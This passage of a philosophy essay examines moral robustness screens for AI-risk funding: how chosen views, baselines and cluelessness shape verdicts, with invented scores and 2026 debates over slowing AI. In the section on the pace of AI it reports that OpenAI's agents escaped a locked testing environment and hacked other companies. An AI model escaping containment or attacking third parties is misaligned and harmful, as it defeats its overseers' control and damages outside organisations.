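This defends the total view well but does little to support the claim that a project is robust. Someone who calls a project robust claims that it is good on every plausible view, so it matters how she chose the views. A pollster who interviews only her friends can't say that the whole town agrees with them, even if each of them is right about everything.

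Another reply is that concern about extinction doesn't depend on one outlook. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gives five possible foundations for it. A catastrophe would harm everyone alive at the time, destroy the future, and betray past generations, who handed down what they had built. It would also show that humanity lacked virtues such as prudence and patience, and it might remove the only beings able to understand the universe.

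These reasons are different enough that someone could reject the total view and still accept several of them. But they support preventing extinction to different degrees and in different forms. Someone concerned mainly with people alive now has to compare AI risk with malaria, and might reasonably prioritise malaria if she thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely. Someone who wants to honour past generations might be dismayed by a future in which people survive but abandon everything they inherited. Someone who cares about the universe being understood might not mind if artificial minds did the understanding.

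Cremer and Kemp make a similar distinction. They agree that many moral theories condemn extinction and that most people would probably want to avoid it, but they deny that many theories support the longtermist claim that the far future matters far more than anything else. For example, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future births. Her view supports work to prevent a violent catastrophe, but gives little reason to spend ten times as much on that work because the future could be vast.

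Ord's list is also one philosopher's account of the reasons other people could have. The list would be better evidence if conservatives, for example, had confirmed that they hold the third reason and would act on it.

Public opinion offers some independent support. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked American adults about a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Only 26% disagreed, although some of the rest may have had no opinion. The poll is more than three years old and covers one country. It also measures approval of a goal, and people who approve of the goal may still oppose a particular way of pursuing it.

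### How assumptions get into a test

A community's assumptions can most obviously affect a robustness test through the list of views. But how analysts simplify those views and which interventions they test can matter just as much.

Rethink Priorities' tool includes a Kantian view, but its scores leave out the acts that view forbids, as the previous section described. The designers also chose each project's default scale partly so that the views would rank the projects in an intuitive order. If the designers misunderstood what a Kantian or an egalitarian would think, this step would have built their misunderstanding into the tool. In the parliament that represents effective altruists, a large group of egalitarian delegates represents people who mainly care about how we treat animals. A trade unionist who saw "egalitarianism" on the list might assume it represented her, but those delegates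 would vote for causes she had never considered.

The choice of interventions can be harder to notice, because a table doesn't show the projects that nobody proposed. Cremer and Kemp give an example from *The Precipice*. Ord acknowledges that slowing or halting AI development could reduce the risk, but he recommends research on aligned AI rather than a moratorium, transparency measures or surveys of citizens. Cremer and Kemp think he either regards the technology as inevitable or wants it for other purposes. Ord could reply that he doubts a moratorium would work, which would be a factual judgment rather than a moral one. Either way, a reader who tests only his recommendations won't learn how a moratorium would score.

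Gebru and Torres would add a different proposal. They argue that nobody can properly test the safety of a system meant to do almost everything, and that researchers should build systems for defined tasks instead. This proposal can be represented as G, a legal limit on general-purpose AI, which scores 80 on the total view, 60 on the suffering-focused view, 60 on the present-people view and −60 on the pro-successor view. These scores, like the earlier ones, are invented.

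If the donor consults only the first three views, G passes the screen. Its average is about 67, compared with 60 for A and 50 for B. Choosing G instead of B also reduces the loss from 70% to 20% on the total view and from 80% to 40% on the present-people view. Much of the loss that seemed to come from seeking robustness therefore came from having few options to choose from. If the donor adds the pro-successor view, G fails, so the critics who want more options also have a stake in who chooses the views.

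### What remedies would cost

The easiest remedy is to publish the list of views. A funder could also publish the scores, the names of the people who chose the views, and the projects it considered and dropped, which would expose all three kinds of assumption. This might take a few days per funding round. It would invite lobbying over which versions of a view to list, since a project can be rejected on the basis of any one of them. Publication helps only if outsiders read the list and the funder is willing to change it.

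Paying outside reviewers would cost more, but still not much, and the difficulty is choosing them. If ten scholars from different traditions each received $5,000 to judge a dozen proposals, the fees would total $50,000. Coefficient Giving spent about $150 million on technical AI safety in 2025.

A poll by CaML, a group that works on making AI systems compassionate, shows how much the choice of whom to ask can matter. CaML asked 14 selected researchers, and then readers of the EA Forum, whether extra work on AI s-risks is more important than extra work on existential risk. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel averaged +1.2 and the forum voters −1.2. A commenter pointed out that about five of the panel worked mainly on animals or digital minds and at least two more focused on suffering. CaML agreed to make this clearer, but said it was useful to ask people who had thought deeply about the subject.

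Both sides had a point. Few people spend years studying astronomical suffering unless they already think it matters, so a funder that wants expert reviewers will often get committed ones. The funder can reduce this problem by letting several groups with different commitments each nominate a few reviewers, and reporting their answers separately instead of averaging them.

Cremer and Kemp want to go further and put policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens. They cite theoretical work on problem-solving to argue that diverse groups make better judgments than uniform groups of experts. That argument is most convincing when a problem has an answer that people can recognise once someone finds it. People have no such way to check whether a small chance of a vast future outweighs a certain benefit today. Cremer and Kemp's stronger argument is that people who will bear a risk should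 have a say in whether to take it. They also expect citizens to block extreme proposals, such as sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny improvement in humanity's cosmic prospects.

An assembly of a hundred randomly chosen people meeting for six weekends would cost about $360,000 if pay, travel and lodging came to $300 per person per day, which is a guess. With staff, experts and recruitment, the total might approach $1 million, and an international assembly with interpreters would cost several times more. A large funder could afford this every few years, but a donor with $1 million to give could not. The process would also take months, which is a drawback when AI is changing quickly.

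How the assembly decides also matters. If every member could veto a project, probably nothing would pass. If the members voted by majority, they could approve a project that five of the hundred found abhorrent, which a robustness screen is meant to prevent. Animals, future people and AI systems would have no seats, and members might never think of them unless an expert brought them up.

A funder could keep the screen and ask the assembly which moral concerns are missing and which projects its members would like to see tested. Someone would have to translate the answers carefully into scores, and analysts from the same narrow community might end up doing it. Timing also matters, because citizens who meet before the funder has drawn up its options can suggest a limit on general-purpose AI, for example, while those who meet afterwards may only get to vote on the funder's list.

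## Status quo bias in the choice of baseline

Even if outsiders chose both the moral views and the projects, a funder would still have to decide what to compare each project with. A positive sign means that an intervention is better than some alternative. The illustrative table compares each intervention with leaving the money unspent, but most funders already support something and are deciding whether to change what they fund.

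Suppose a donor considers the first three views in the table and already gives all her money to C (incident reporting). The next table shows what she would gain or lose on each view by switching to another option. Each entry is that option's score minus C's, so these numbers are invented too.

| Switch from C to | Total view | Suffering-focused view | Present-people view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: prevent extinction | +90 | −25 | +75 |
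| B: prevent cruelty and conflict | +20 | +95 | −5 |
| D: protect AI systems | +5 | +55 | −30 |
| Half A, half B | +55 | +35 | +35 |

Each of the other three options does better than C on two of the three views and worse on the third. If a loss on any view rules out a change, the money stays with C, although C has the lowest average of the four. B easily passed this test when the baseline was unspent money, but it fails when the baseline is C because it scores five points lower on the present-people view. The donor can avoid this problem by testing whole portfolios, because an equal mix of A and B beats C on all three views.

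Mixing would not help if her money already went to A. Nothing else scores as high as A on the total view, so every change would fail the robustness test, even though A failed it when compared with unspent money. The same would be true if she started with B, because nothing else scores as high on the suffering-focused view. Two donors with identical beliefs could keep funding different projects for years just because they started with different grants.

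In a choice between two options, swapping the baseline reverses the sign of each moral view's evaluation. If the views all agree on which option is better, that option is chosen whichever one is the baseline. If they disagree, neither option is robustly better than the other, so the baseline is kept by default. The choice of baseline therefore decides the disputed cases, which are the ones where people most want guidance.

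### The reversal tests

People often favour an arrangement simply because it is the one they have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the customers with the reliable supply preferred to keep it, and only 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, about 58% preferred to keep their unreliable service, and 5.8% wanted the reliable one. Any single study like this could have other explanations, but Bostrom and Ord report that further experiments have ruled out many of them.

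Wording alone can set the baseline. In another experiment, people chose between two responses to a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When researchers described the results as lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain over a one-third chance of saving all 600. When they described the same results as deaths, only 22% chose the certain option. The baseline is 600 deaths in the first wording and no deaths in the second.

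Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. To detect it, they ask people who think a change would be bad whether the opposite change would also be bad. Their example is a safe way of raising human intelligence. Most people who think it would do more harm than good would also object to lowering intelligence, so they have to explain why the present level is the best one. When a quantity can take many values, very few are better than all their neighbours, so it would be a coincidence if the current value were one of them.

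The reversal test also applies to the demand for robustness. Suppose the donor gives 30% of her money to A and the rest to C. Raising A's share would be worse on the suffering-focused view, and lowering it would be worse on the other two, so the screen blocks both changes. It would also block both if A's share were 10% or 90%. Each view passes the reversal test, because its supporters want A's share to move in a definite direction. But the rule for combining the views makes every split look impossible to improve, so the donor can't tell whether 30% is a good share from the fact that no change passes the screen.

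A supporter of the screen could reply that she never called the split good and only refused to impose a loss on anyone's values. But keeping the split also imposes a loss, because it scores 37 on the total view when 100 is available. The donor could avoid that loss as easily as the one on the suffering-focused view.

Bostrom and Ord also offer a double reversal test, in which the water supply contains a poison that will cause mild brain damage and that nobody can remove. Scientists have a cheap gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage, and almost everyone would agree to use it. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent that. This suggests that higher intelligence is an improvement, and that people had a reason to use the therapy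 even without the poison.

A donor can apply this test to her refusal to fund A. Suppose a foundation that funds extinction-prevention research collapses, and she endows a permanent institute to keep the total amount of research the same. The foundation then recovers and resumes its funding. If she would not close her institute, she seems to want more of this research than there was originally, and her earlier refusal may only have been a preference for the existing amount. A committed supporter of a suffering-focused view can answer consistently, because he would not have founded the institute. The test works less well for grants than for gene therapy, because closing an institute would not recover the money spent founding it. A donor can therefore sensibly keep one that she would not have paid to create.

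### Reasons for favouring the baseline

Bostrom and Ord accept that people can have good reasons to leave things as they are, such as the cost of changing. The metric system is better than the American one, but switching may cost the United States more than it is worth. They would also see no point in a treatment that made everyone four inches taller, since clothes, buildings and vehicles are made for people of the present height.

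Switching grants also causes losses, because grantees lose staff and funders lose expertise. These losses justify requiring a minimum gain before any change, but they don't justify rejecting every change that is worse on some view. Even if switching lowered the score by 30 points on every view, the equal mix of A and B would still beat C by 25, 5 and 5 points.

Risk is another reason to favour the status quo, though Bostrom and Ord think uncertainty supports it only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could have listed some dangers but could not have imagined poetry or medicine. People may reject a change partly because its dangers are easier to picture than its benefits.

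Irreversible losses deserve extra caution, but this gives the baseline no special protection, because changing nothing can also lead to one.

Many people distinguish between doing and allowing harm, and think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent the same amount. Bostrom and Ord leave room for this view by limiting their argument to consequences. If the view is right, the baseline matters morally, because a person is not responsible for what would happen without her involvement in the way she is responsible for the effects of her acts. For a donor, this supports treating unspent money as the baseline, rather than her current grants. If she stops giving to C and gives to B instead, she usually hasn't harmed the people C would have helped, unless she had promised them the money.

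### The 2026 dispute over the pace of AI

All these defences are easier to apply when the baseline does not change. Bostrom and Ord point out that "status quo" can mean either the present state of something or what will happen if nobody intervenes, and in AI these are very different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% today and will rise to 3% if nobody acts, while a new safety law would hold it to 2%. The law looks bad if the baseline is today's 1%, but good if it is the 3% expected without the law.

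In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chief executive Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary.

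People who disagree about slowing down now can still agree to prepare for it, so this request is closer to being robust than a slowdown would be. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thought the request should ideally be uncontroversial. But some critics saw even the preparations as a step towards international tyranny, and on a view that puts liberty first, they might do more harm than good.

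Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He treats slowing down as a change that needs a justification, and argues that the justification now exists.

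Other people set further conditions on a slowdown. Amodei himself insisted that it not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI, as Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts.

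Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts the burden of proof on those who would continue AI development. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance or a more than 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed like this about its safety. The comparison is fair about the danger, but closing a bridge stops everyone from crossing it, whereas a company that stops training leaves its rivals free to continue. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, proposed a ban on superintelligence that governments would lift only after certain conditions were met. *AISN 65 Measuring Automation and Superintelligence* reports more than 50,000 signatures on the institute's statement.

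A robustness screen can reject whichever option is being compared with the baseline. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a two-year slowdown scores 40 on the total view and 10 on the suffering-focused view compared with carrying on, but −5 on the present-people view, because some people alive today would die waiting for cures. The slowdown fails because one score is negative. If slowing down is the baseline instead, carrying on scores −40, −10 and 5, so it fails too. A slowdown combined with extra money for medical research might pass against either baseline, much as the mix of A and B did against C.

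The reversal test is useful here because nobody chose the current pace of AI development. A person who opposes slowing it down can ask whether it should go faster. If she says yes, she passes the test, and so does someone like Amodei who wants it to go slower. If she thinks both changes would be bad, she has to explain how competition between a few companies produced the right speed. Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less conclusive for very large changes. A person can reject both a permanent ban and a tenfold acceleration without thinking that today's pace is ideal.

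The pace is also changing. Amodei says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Keeping last spring's pace would therefore require an intervention, because AI would advance faster without one. Suppose companies adopted a speed limit that exactly cancelled the acceleration, and the acceleration later ended. Keeping the limit would then make AI advance more slowly than it did before the acceleration, so companies that would keep it must think the earlier pace was too fast.

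Companies have since restrained themselves in several ways. OpenAI said it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). On November 30 it proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before moving past each successive level of capability. This would put the burden of proof on continuing development.

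The same day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but outlined a law that would slow development. Under that law, companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligent AI. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days and that it postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. A company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors, which may be why Anthropic's voluntary period is so much shorter than the one it wants in law.

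The distinction between doing and allowing gives companies and governments different defaults. Training a new model is something a company does, so if the model kills people, the company can't claim that it only allowed the deaths. A government that does not interfere is only allowing the harm. But a government that bans the training is also acting, and patients who would have been cured could object. Even a short delay in finding a cure can matter, as it did for Amodei's father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Most people judge someone who turns back a rescue boat more harshly than someone who never sent one, and banning research that would have produced a cure seems closer to turning the boat back.

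### Four possible baselines

Doing nothing is a clear baseline for a donor, who can leave her money in the bank. It is less clear for an AI company, because doing nothing could mean training no new models or changing none of its plans.

The right baseline for estimating an intervention's effects is the current trend, meaning what will happen if nobody carries out the intervention. This requires a forecast, so a disagreement about facts can look like a disagreement about values. Two people with the same moral view may disagree about whether a law is beneficial or harmful because one expects AI progress to stall soon and the other expects it to accelerate.

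That forecast includes what other people would do, which can reverse a verdict. Suppose a second funder will pay for A if the donor doesn't, and will spend the money on B if she does. If she funds A, the only effect is that B gets more money, so her grant scores 30, 100 and 20 on the first three views and passes the screen, although A itself fails it. She would need to know the other funder's plans, which people often guess badly.

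For AI companies, the uncertainty is about how rivals would respond. OpenAI said it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads Amodei's worry about authoritarian states as an objection to pausing without China, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. A pause by one company and a pause by all companies are different interventions, and someone who calls both "a pause" may judge one to be good or bad based on the effects of the other.

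Comparing each option with a random alternative would remove the status quo's advantage. Choosing among A, B, C and D at random scores about 39, 36 and 35 on average on the first three views. None of the four beats these averages on every view, and C is worse on all three. An equal mix of A and B beats them on every view. But the result depends on which alternatives are on the list. Adding four worthless projects would lower the averages to about 19, 18 and 17.5, and B would then beat them on every view.

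The weaker rule from the discussion of portfolios, which rejects an option only when another does better on some view and worse on none, needs no baseline. Under that rule, the donor should move her money out of C, whether C was her oldest grant or a new proposal. But governments could not use it to decide how fast AI should advance. On the invented scores for a slowdown, neither slowing down nor carrying on is better on every view, so the rule rejects neither, and somebody has to weigh the views to choose between them.

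## Whether anything is robust when long-run effects are unknowable

Every score in the illustrative table depends on a forecast of what an intervention will do. Most of the effects of any act lie in the distant future, where forecasts are worst, so even someone sure of her moral view and her baseline may be unable to tell whether a project does good. Philosophers call this cluelessness, the lack of any justified judgment about whether an act's total consequences are better or worse than the alternative's. If cluelessness is as common as some of them think, there is no justified way to assign the positive or negative signs that a robustness screen relies on.

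### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves imagines someone helping an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of both their journeys, and of the journeys of people they pass. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds changes which child it is. The help therefore leads to everything that child and all its descendants do, and the total effect of those acts is almost certainly larger than the benefit to the old lady.

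The long-run effects probably won't cancel out. A person who tosses a coin before each step to decide whether to go left or right tends to end up further from her starting point the more steps she takes. So nobody can know whether helping an old lady will turn out for the best.

Greaves thinks unknowable long-run effects shouldn't trouble a person deciding whether to help someone. Helping might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past, and the helper has no reason to think either more likely. In such cases, which Greaves calls simple cluelessness, these effects cancel exactly in expectation.

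The philosopher James Lenman had objected that such reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, under which people should treat possibilities as equally likely when they have no evidence favouring any. The resulting probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided, as they do for a donor who spreads her credence evenly over moral views. Greaves agrees that the general principle fails, but points out that it plainly works in some cases, such as a coin you know nothing about, and she thinks it also works in the case of the old lady.

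Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons to expect one act to have better long-run effects, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is malaria nets. Saving a child's life adds to the population, though lower child mortality may reduce birth rates. People disagree about whether a larger population would be good or bad. Foreign charities may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. Unlike the story about the dictator, none of these arguments has a mirror image that cancels it.

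### Ranges of probability

Greaves suggests that in such cases, a person's beliefs might be better represented by the set of all probabilities their evidence leaves open than by a single credence.

Suppose a donor who holds the total view is considering a grant for research on controlling AI systems that have bad goals. The grant is worth 100 points if it works and −150 if it backfires by making companies overconfident. (These numbers are invented, like the others in this section unless a source is named.) If the probability that it backfires is *q*, its expected value is

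100(1 − *q*) − 150*q* = 100 − 250*q*

That comes to 50 points if *q* is 20%, zero if it is 40%, and −25 if it is 50%. If her evidence rules out nothing between 20% and 50%, the grant's value could be anywhere from −25 to 50, so she can't tell whether it does more good than harm on the total view. Taking the midpoint, 12.5, would mean setting *q* at 35%, which she has no more reason to choose than 30% or 45%.

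For beliefs like these, the maximality rule permits an option unless some other option is better on every probability in the set. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen compared giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, with giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. He concluded that someone who cares only about total consequences can't say that giving to the malaria charity is better.

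*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) puts illustrative numbers on his case. Saving a child is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. The future is worth −100 if humanity runs out of resources and 50 if it doesn't. With the wish, the chance of running out is 30%, so that donation is worth 6. With the nets, population growth could make the chance anything from 30% to 80%, so that donation is worth between 15 and −60. Neither donation is better at every probability in that range, so the rule permits both.

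Greaves considers two other rules. One permits an option only if no alternative beats it on any probability in the set, which would forbid both donations. The other makes it indeterminate whether either donation is permissible. She finds this the most promising, because it best explains why such choices feel uncomfortable. But she isn't sure how serious the problem is, because choosing a degree course or whether to have children has the same structure, and most people manage such choices without despair.

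Maximality also weakens the case for a robustness screen, because an option that passes a test against the baseline isn't necessarily better than one that fails it. Suppose C (incident reporting) were worth 10 points on the total view at every probability. It would always beat unspent money, while the control grant sometimes would not. But maximality gives the donor no reason to prefer C to the control grant, which is worth more than C at some probabilities and less at others.

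### The argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks the problem covers every choice a person might make for the sake of everyone affected, anywhere and at any time. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restated in June an argument he had set out in a series of essays the year before:

1. To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, you need reason to expect that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up all their possible consequences, would give the first a higher expected value.
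2. If your understanding of the consequences is too coarse, you have no reason to expect this of either act.
3. Your understanding is that coarse for any two acts you could compare.
4. Therefore you are never justified in preferring one act to another on impartial grounds.

The first premise is meant to rule out relying on rules of thumb. A rule such as "prevent disasters" may favour a project, but this is an impartial reason to prefer it only if the projects the rule favours tend to have better total consequences, and someone would have to show that they do.

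The second premise is that exact expected values are unjustified, because nothing supports one figure over many others, and that people can't always compare two acts even with a best guess. An intuition that one act is better counts as evidence, but if the other evidence is impossible to weigh, adding the intuition doesn't settle which act is better.

The third premise is mainly about facts. People can describe the future only in broad categories, and "AI takes over" covers an enormous range of outcomes, some far better than others. People also fail to think of many possibilities, a problem DiGiovanni calls unawareness. Past discoveries have often reversed people's judgments. For example, someone who had never heard of the alignment problem might sensibly want to hurry towards superintelligent AI to prevent other disasters. More such discoveries may follow, and the possibilities people have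 thought of aren't a fair sample, since people tend to notice the ones that interest them.

DiGiovanni thinks honesty and compassion can still guide a person who is clueless about total consequences, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters. He also accepts that much better evidence and theories might one day make some acts comparable. He says he is relatively confused about the first premise and about the part of the second that rejects best guesses.

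### Whether the target is good and whether the work reaches it

In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, DiGiovanni distinguishes two ways a project can be robust. It is outcome-robust if moving its target in the intended direction would be good, and implementation-robust if the work would move the target that way without doing harm elsewhere that might outweigh the benefit. In both cases "robust" means that the argument doesn't depend on things that are unusually hard to estimate.

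Work to prevent an AI takeover could fail on either count. It isn't outcome-robust if nobody can tell whether space settled by humans would be better than space settled by misaligned AI systems, since each category includes very different futures. It isn't implementation-robust if safety research might make AI companies complacent and make a takeover more likely, or if it might raise the risk of a great-power war fought with new weapons.

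Agreement among moral views settles neither question. In the illustrative table, A (preventing extinction) scores 100 under both the total view and the present-people view. But the total view is only a rule for adding up well-being. Someone who supports A on that view also relies on a separate forecast that a future run by humans would contain more well-being than one run by AI systems.

Incident reporting (C) shows how implementation can fail. C scores 10, 5, 25 and 5 on the four views, which all assume that published reports make AI safer. Suppose that, with probability *q*, the reports instead give everyone false confidence and do twice as much harm on each view as they would otherwise have done good. Every score is then multiplied by 1 − 3*q*. If *q* could be anything from 10% to 50%, the scores run from 7 to −5 on the total view, from 17.5 to −12.5 on the present-people view, and from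 3.5 to −2.5 on the other two. The four views agree at any given *q* about whether C does good or harm, but the answer depends on *q*, which is uncertain. A fifth view that relied on the same forecast about reporting would provide no further evidence.

### Replies to the argument

In a defence of giving priority to the far future, Greaves and William MacAskill took no position on whether credences should be imprecise, but doubted that any plausible degree of imprecision would undermine their case. They thought no reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which work to reduce AI risk saves only one life per $100,000, though they admitted that this was less clear than their claim about a single best estimate. A similar reply about the control grant above would be that no reasonable person could put its chance of backfiring at 40% or more.

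Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a biological weapon, and warnings about a danger can give bad actors ideas. They add that nobody has a principled way to assign probabilities to possibilities that nobody has thought of. Their examples show that safety work can backfire. Whether the chance of that could reasonably be high enough to cancel the benefit depends on the project, and the examples don't settle it. The arguments about unknown possibilities are a more serious problem for Greaves and MacAskill, because they apply to every project, however carefully chosen.

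MacAskill has also argued that the chance of doing more good than expected cancels out unknown harms. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they balance exactly. When people discover a new danger, they should revise their beliefs about what else they have missed, which breaks the symmetry between unknown harms and benefits. A commenter replied that this was good news, because a person who knows which way her estimates are biased can correct them. DiGiovanni said that the information suggests several directions and that it is unclear how to combine them.

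Gregory Lewis points to forecasters, who beat chance on hard questions about international politics. He thinks that if their guesses deserve some trust, similar guesses about which acts do more good should also be better than nothing. But forecasters learn within months or years whether they were right, while nobody has ever been able to check a judgment about an act's total consequences.

In *A case for ignoring unawareness*, Toby Crisford (2026) considers a practical response to the argument from unawareness. If the argument is right, a person has no good reason to choose any act over another, so she may as well assume it is wrong. He acknowledges that this works only if impartial concern is her sole reason for acting. Someone who also cares about honesty could treat the argument as a reason to be guided by honesty instead.

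People who think the argument fails still have to decide which part of it fails. DiGiovanni points out that someone who would rather ignore the effects she can't judge arguably ought to favour causes that help people soon. Someone who trusts best guesses should look for the project that looks best after counting as many strange considerations as possible. Someone who accepts the first two premises, but thinks the third doesn't apply to a few cautious steps, should take those steps, which might mean saving money until the situation is clearer.

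### The 2026 competition

The essay competition of August 2026 invited criticism of DiGiovanni's argument. The judges, Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni, awarded three prizes but withheld a further one of up to $50,000. Aldred and Tremlett report that the entries did not significantly change the judges' minds. This is weak evidence that the argument withstood the criticism, because DiGiovanni was judging objections to his own work and another judge had worked with him on related papers.

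Elliott Thornley won first prize. As Clifton describes the essay, it accepts that probabilities can be imprecise and shows that some comparisons are still justified. For example, suppose project X scores 120 if AI progress is slow and −80 if it is fast, project Y scores the reverse, and project Z scores 5 either way. If the chance of fast progress could be anything from 20% to 80%, maximality permits Z, because Z beats X at the top of that range and Y at the bottom. But Z is never the best option, since X or Y has an expected score of at least 20 at every probability. Tossing a coin between X and Y gives an expected score of 20 whatever the chance of fast progress, which is always higher than Z's 5.

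The conclusion that no preference is ever justified is then false. Clifton wonders whether people with imprecise beliefs have to prefer the coin toss, but a donor can instead give half her money to each project. The same reasoning favoured testing whole portfolios. It also counts against Z, the only one of the three that would pass a screen testing each project separately.

Thornley then recommends options that are uniquely best on at least one reasonable probability. A donor who would say 40% if forced to estimate the chance of fast progress could choose X, which is the best option at that probability. Clifton considers this very weak support for a choice. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company, for example, might be best on one reasonable set of beliefs but terrible on another, on which leaving to campaign for a pause would be better.

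Magnus Vinding shared second place. According to the judges, he objects that the verdict under maximality can change abruptly. If 99 probabilities favour a project, adding a single extreme one that doesn't turns a clear preference into no preference. He proposes degrees of preference. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For the control grant, which ranges from −25 to 50, against unspent money at zero, this gives 12.5 ÷ 37.5, or one third, a mild preference for the grant.

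Clifton worries that nobody knows where the ranges end. If the chance of backfiring could be as high as 65%, the grant's range runs from −62.5 to 50 and the formula gives about −0.11, a slight preference for keeping the money. Minimax regret has a similar weakness, because it depends on upper limits that people have to guess. Mogensen is unsure what a degree of preference means when someone has to choose one option or another. Still, Vinding's method gives people something to work on, and he suggests doing research to narrow the ranges and building up resources with many uses.

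The other second-place essay, by an author writing as "Impartial Partially", defends a way of leaving unknowable effects out of the decision.

### Bracketing

Many people would say that a donor who can't judge the long-run effects of malaria nets should decide based on the effects she can judge. Kollin and colleagues call this bracketing and turn it into two precise rules.

Bottom-up bracketing asks, for each person affected, whether one option is better for that person under every reasonable set of probabilities. It then leaves out everyone for whom the answer is unclear and adds up the effects on the rest. In Mogensen's case, it leaves out future generations and compares saving a child with malaria nets, worth 10, to granting a wish, worth 1. On this method, the donor should pay for the nets.

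Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups of people for whom one option is clearly better in total. If the same option is better for all of these groups, the rule recommends it. It also recommends the nets. The rules give different answers in a case like the following, where an event might have any probability from 0 to 1.

| | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Option J | Ann 1, Ben 10, Cara 0 | Ann 1, Ben 0, Cara 10 |
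| Option K | Ann 0, Ben 0, Cara 20 | Ann 0, Ben 20, Cara 0 |

J is certainly better for Ann, by one point. For Ben and Cara the better option depends on the event, so bottom-up bracketing leaves them out and selects J. But K totals 20 whatever happens, against 11 for J. Top-down bracketing selects K because K is clearly better for the three of them together, and Kollin and colleagues favour top-down bracketing for that reason.

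*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) argues that they rejected the other rule too quickly. Ann would object if we chose K, while neither Ben nor Cara could complain about either choice, given what we know. If altruism is concern for particular people and not for a total, we have a reason to choose J and none to choose K. Mogensen replied that this depends on how we identify people. Suppose we call whoever would get 20 under K "Twiggy". Choosing J is then certain to be worse for Twiggy, who would get nothing. People who don't exist yet are especially easy to describe in more than one way, so the method is least reliable for the long-run effects it was meant to handle.

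Both versions can rank options in a circle. In this example, Dan's scores are certain and Eve's depend on an event of unknown probability.

| | Dan | Eve if the event happens | Eve if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option L | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Option M | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Option N | 0 | 10 | 20 |

L beats M, because the comparison is unclear for Eve and L is better for Dan. M beats N for the same reason. But N beats L, because N is better for Eve in either case, and she gains more than Dan loses. Someone who follows this circular ranking one step at a time can end up with a slightly worse version of L when she could have kept L. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by first discarding any plan that ever involves choosing an option with clearly worse total consequences, then applying bracketing only to the rest. They concede that their method may not always recommend gathering useful information,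 even when a person obviously should.

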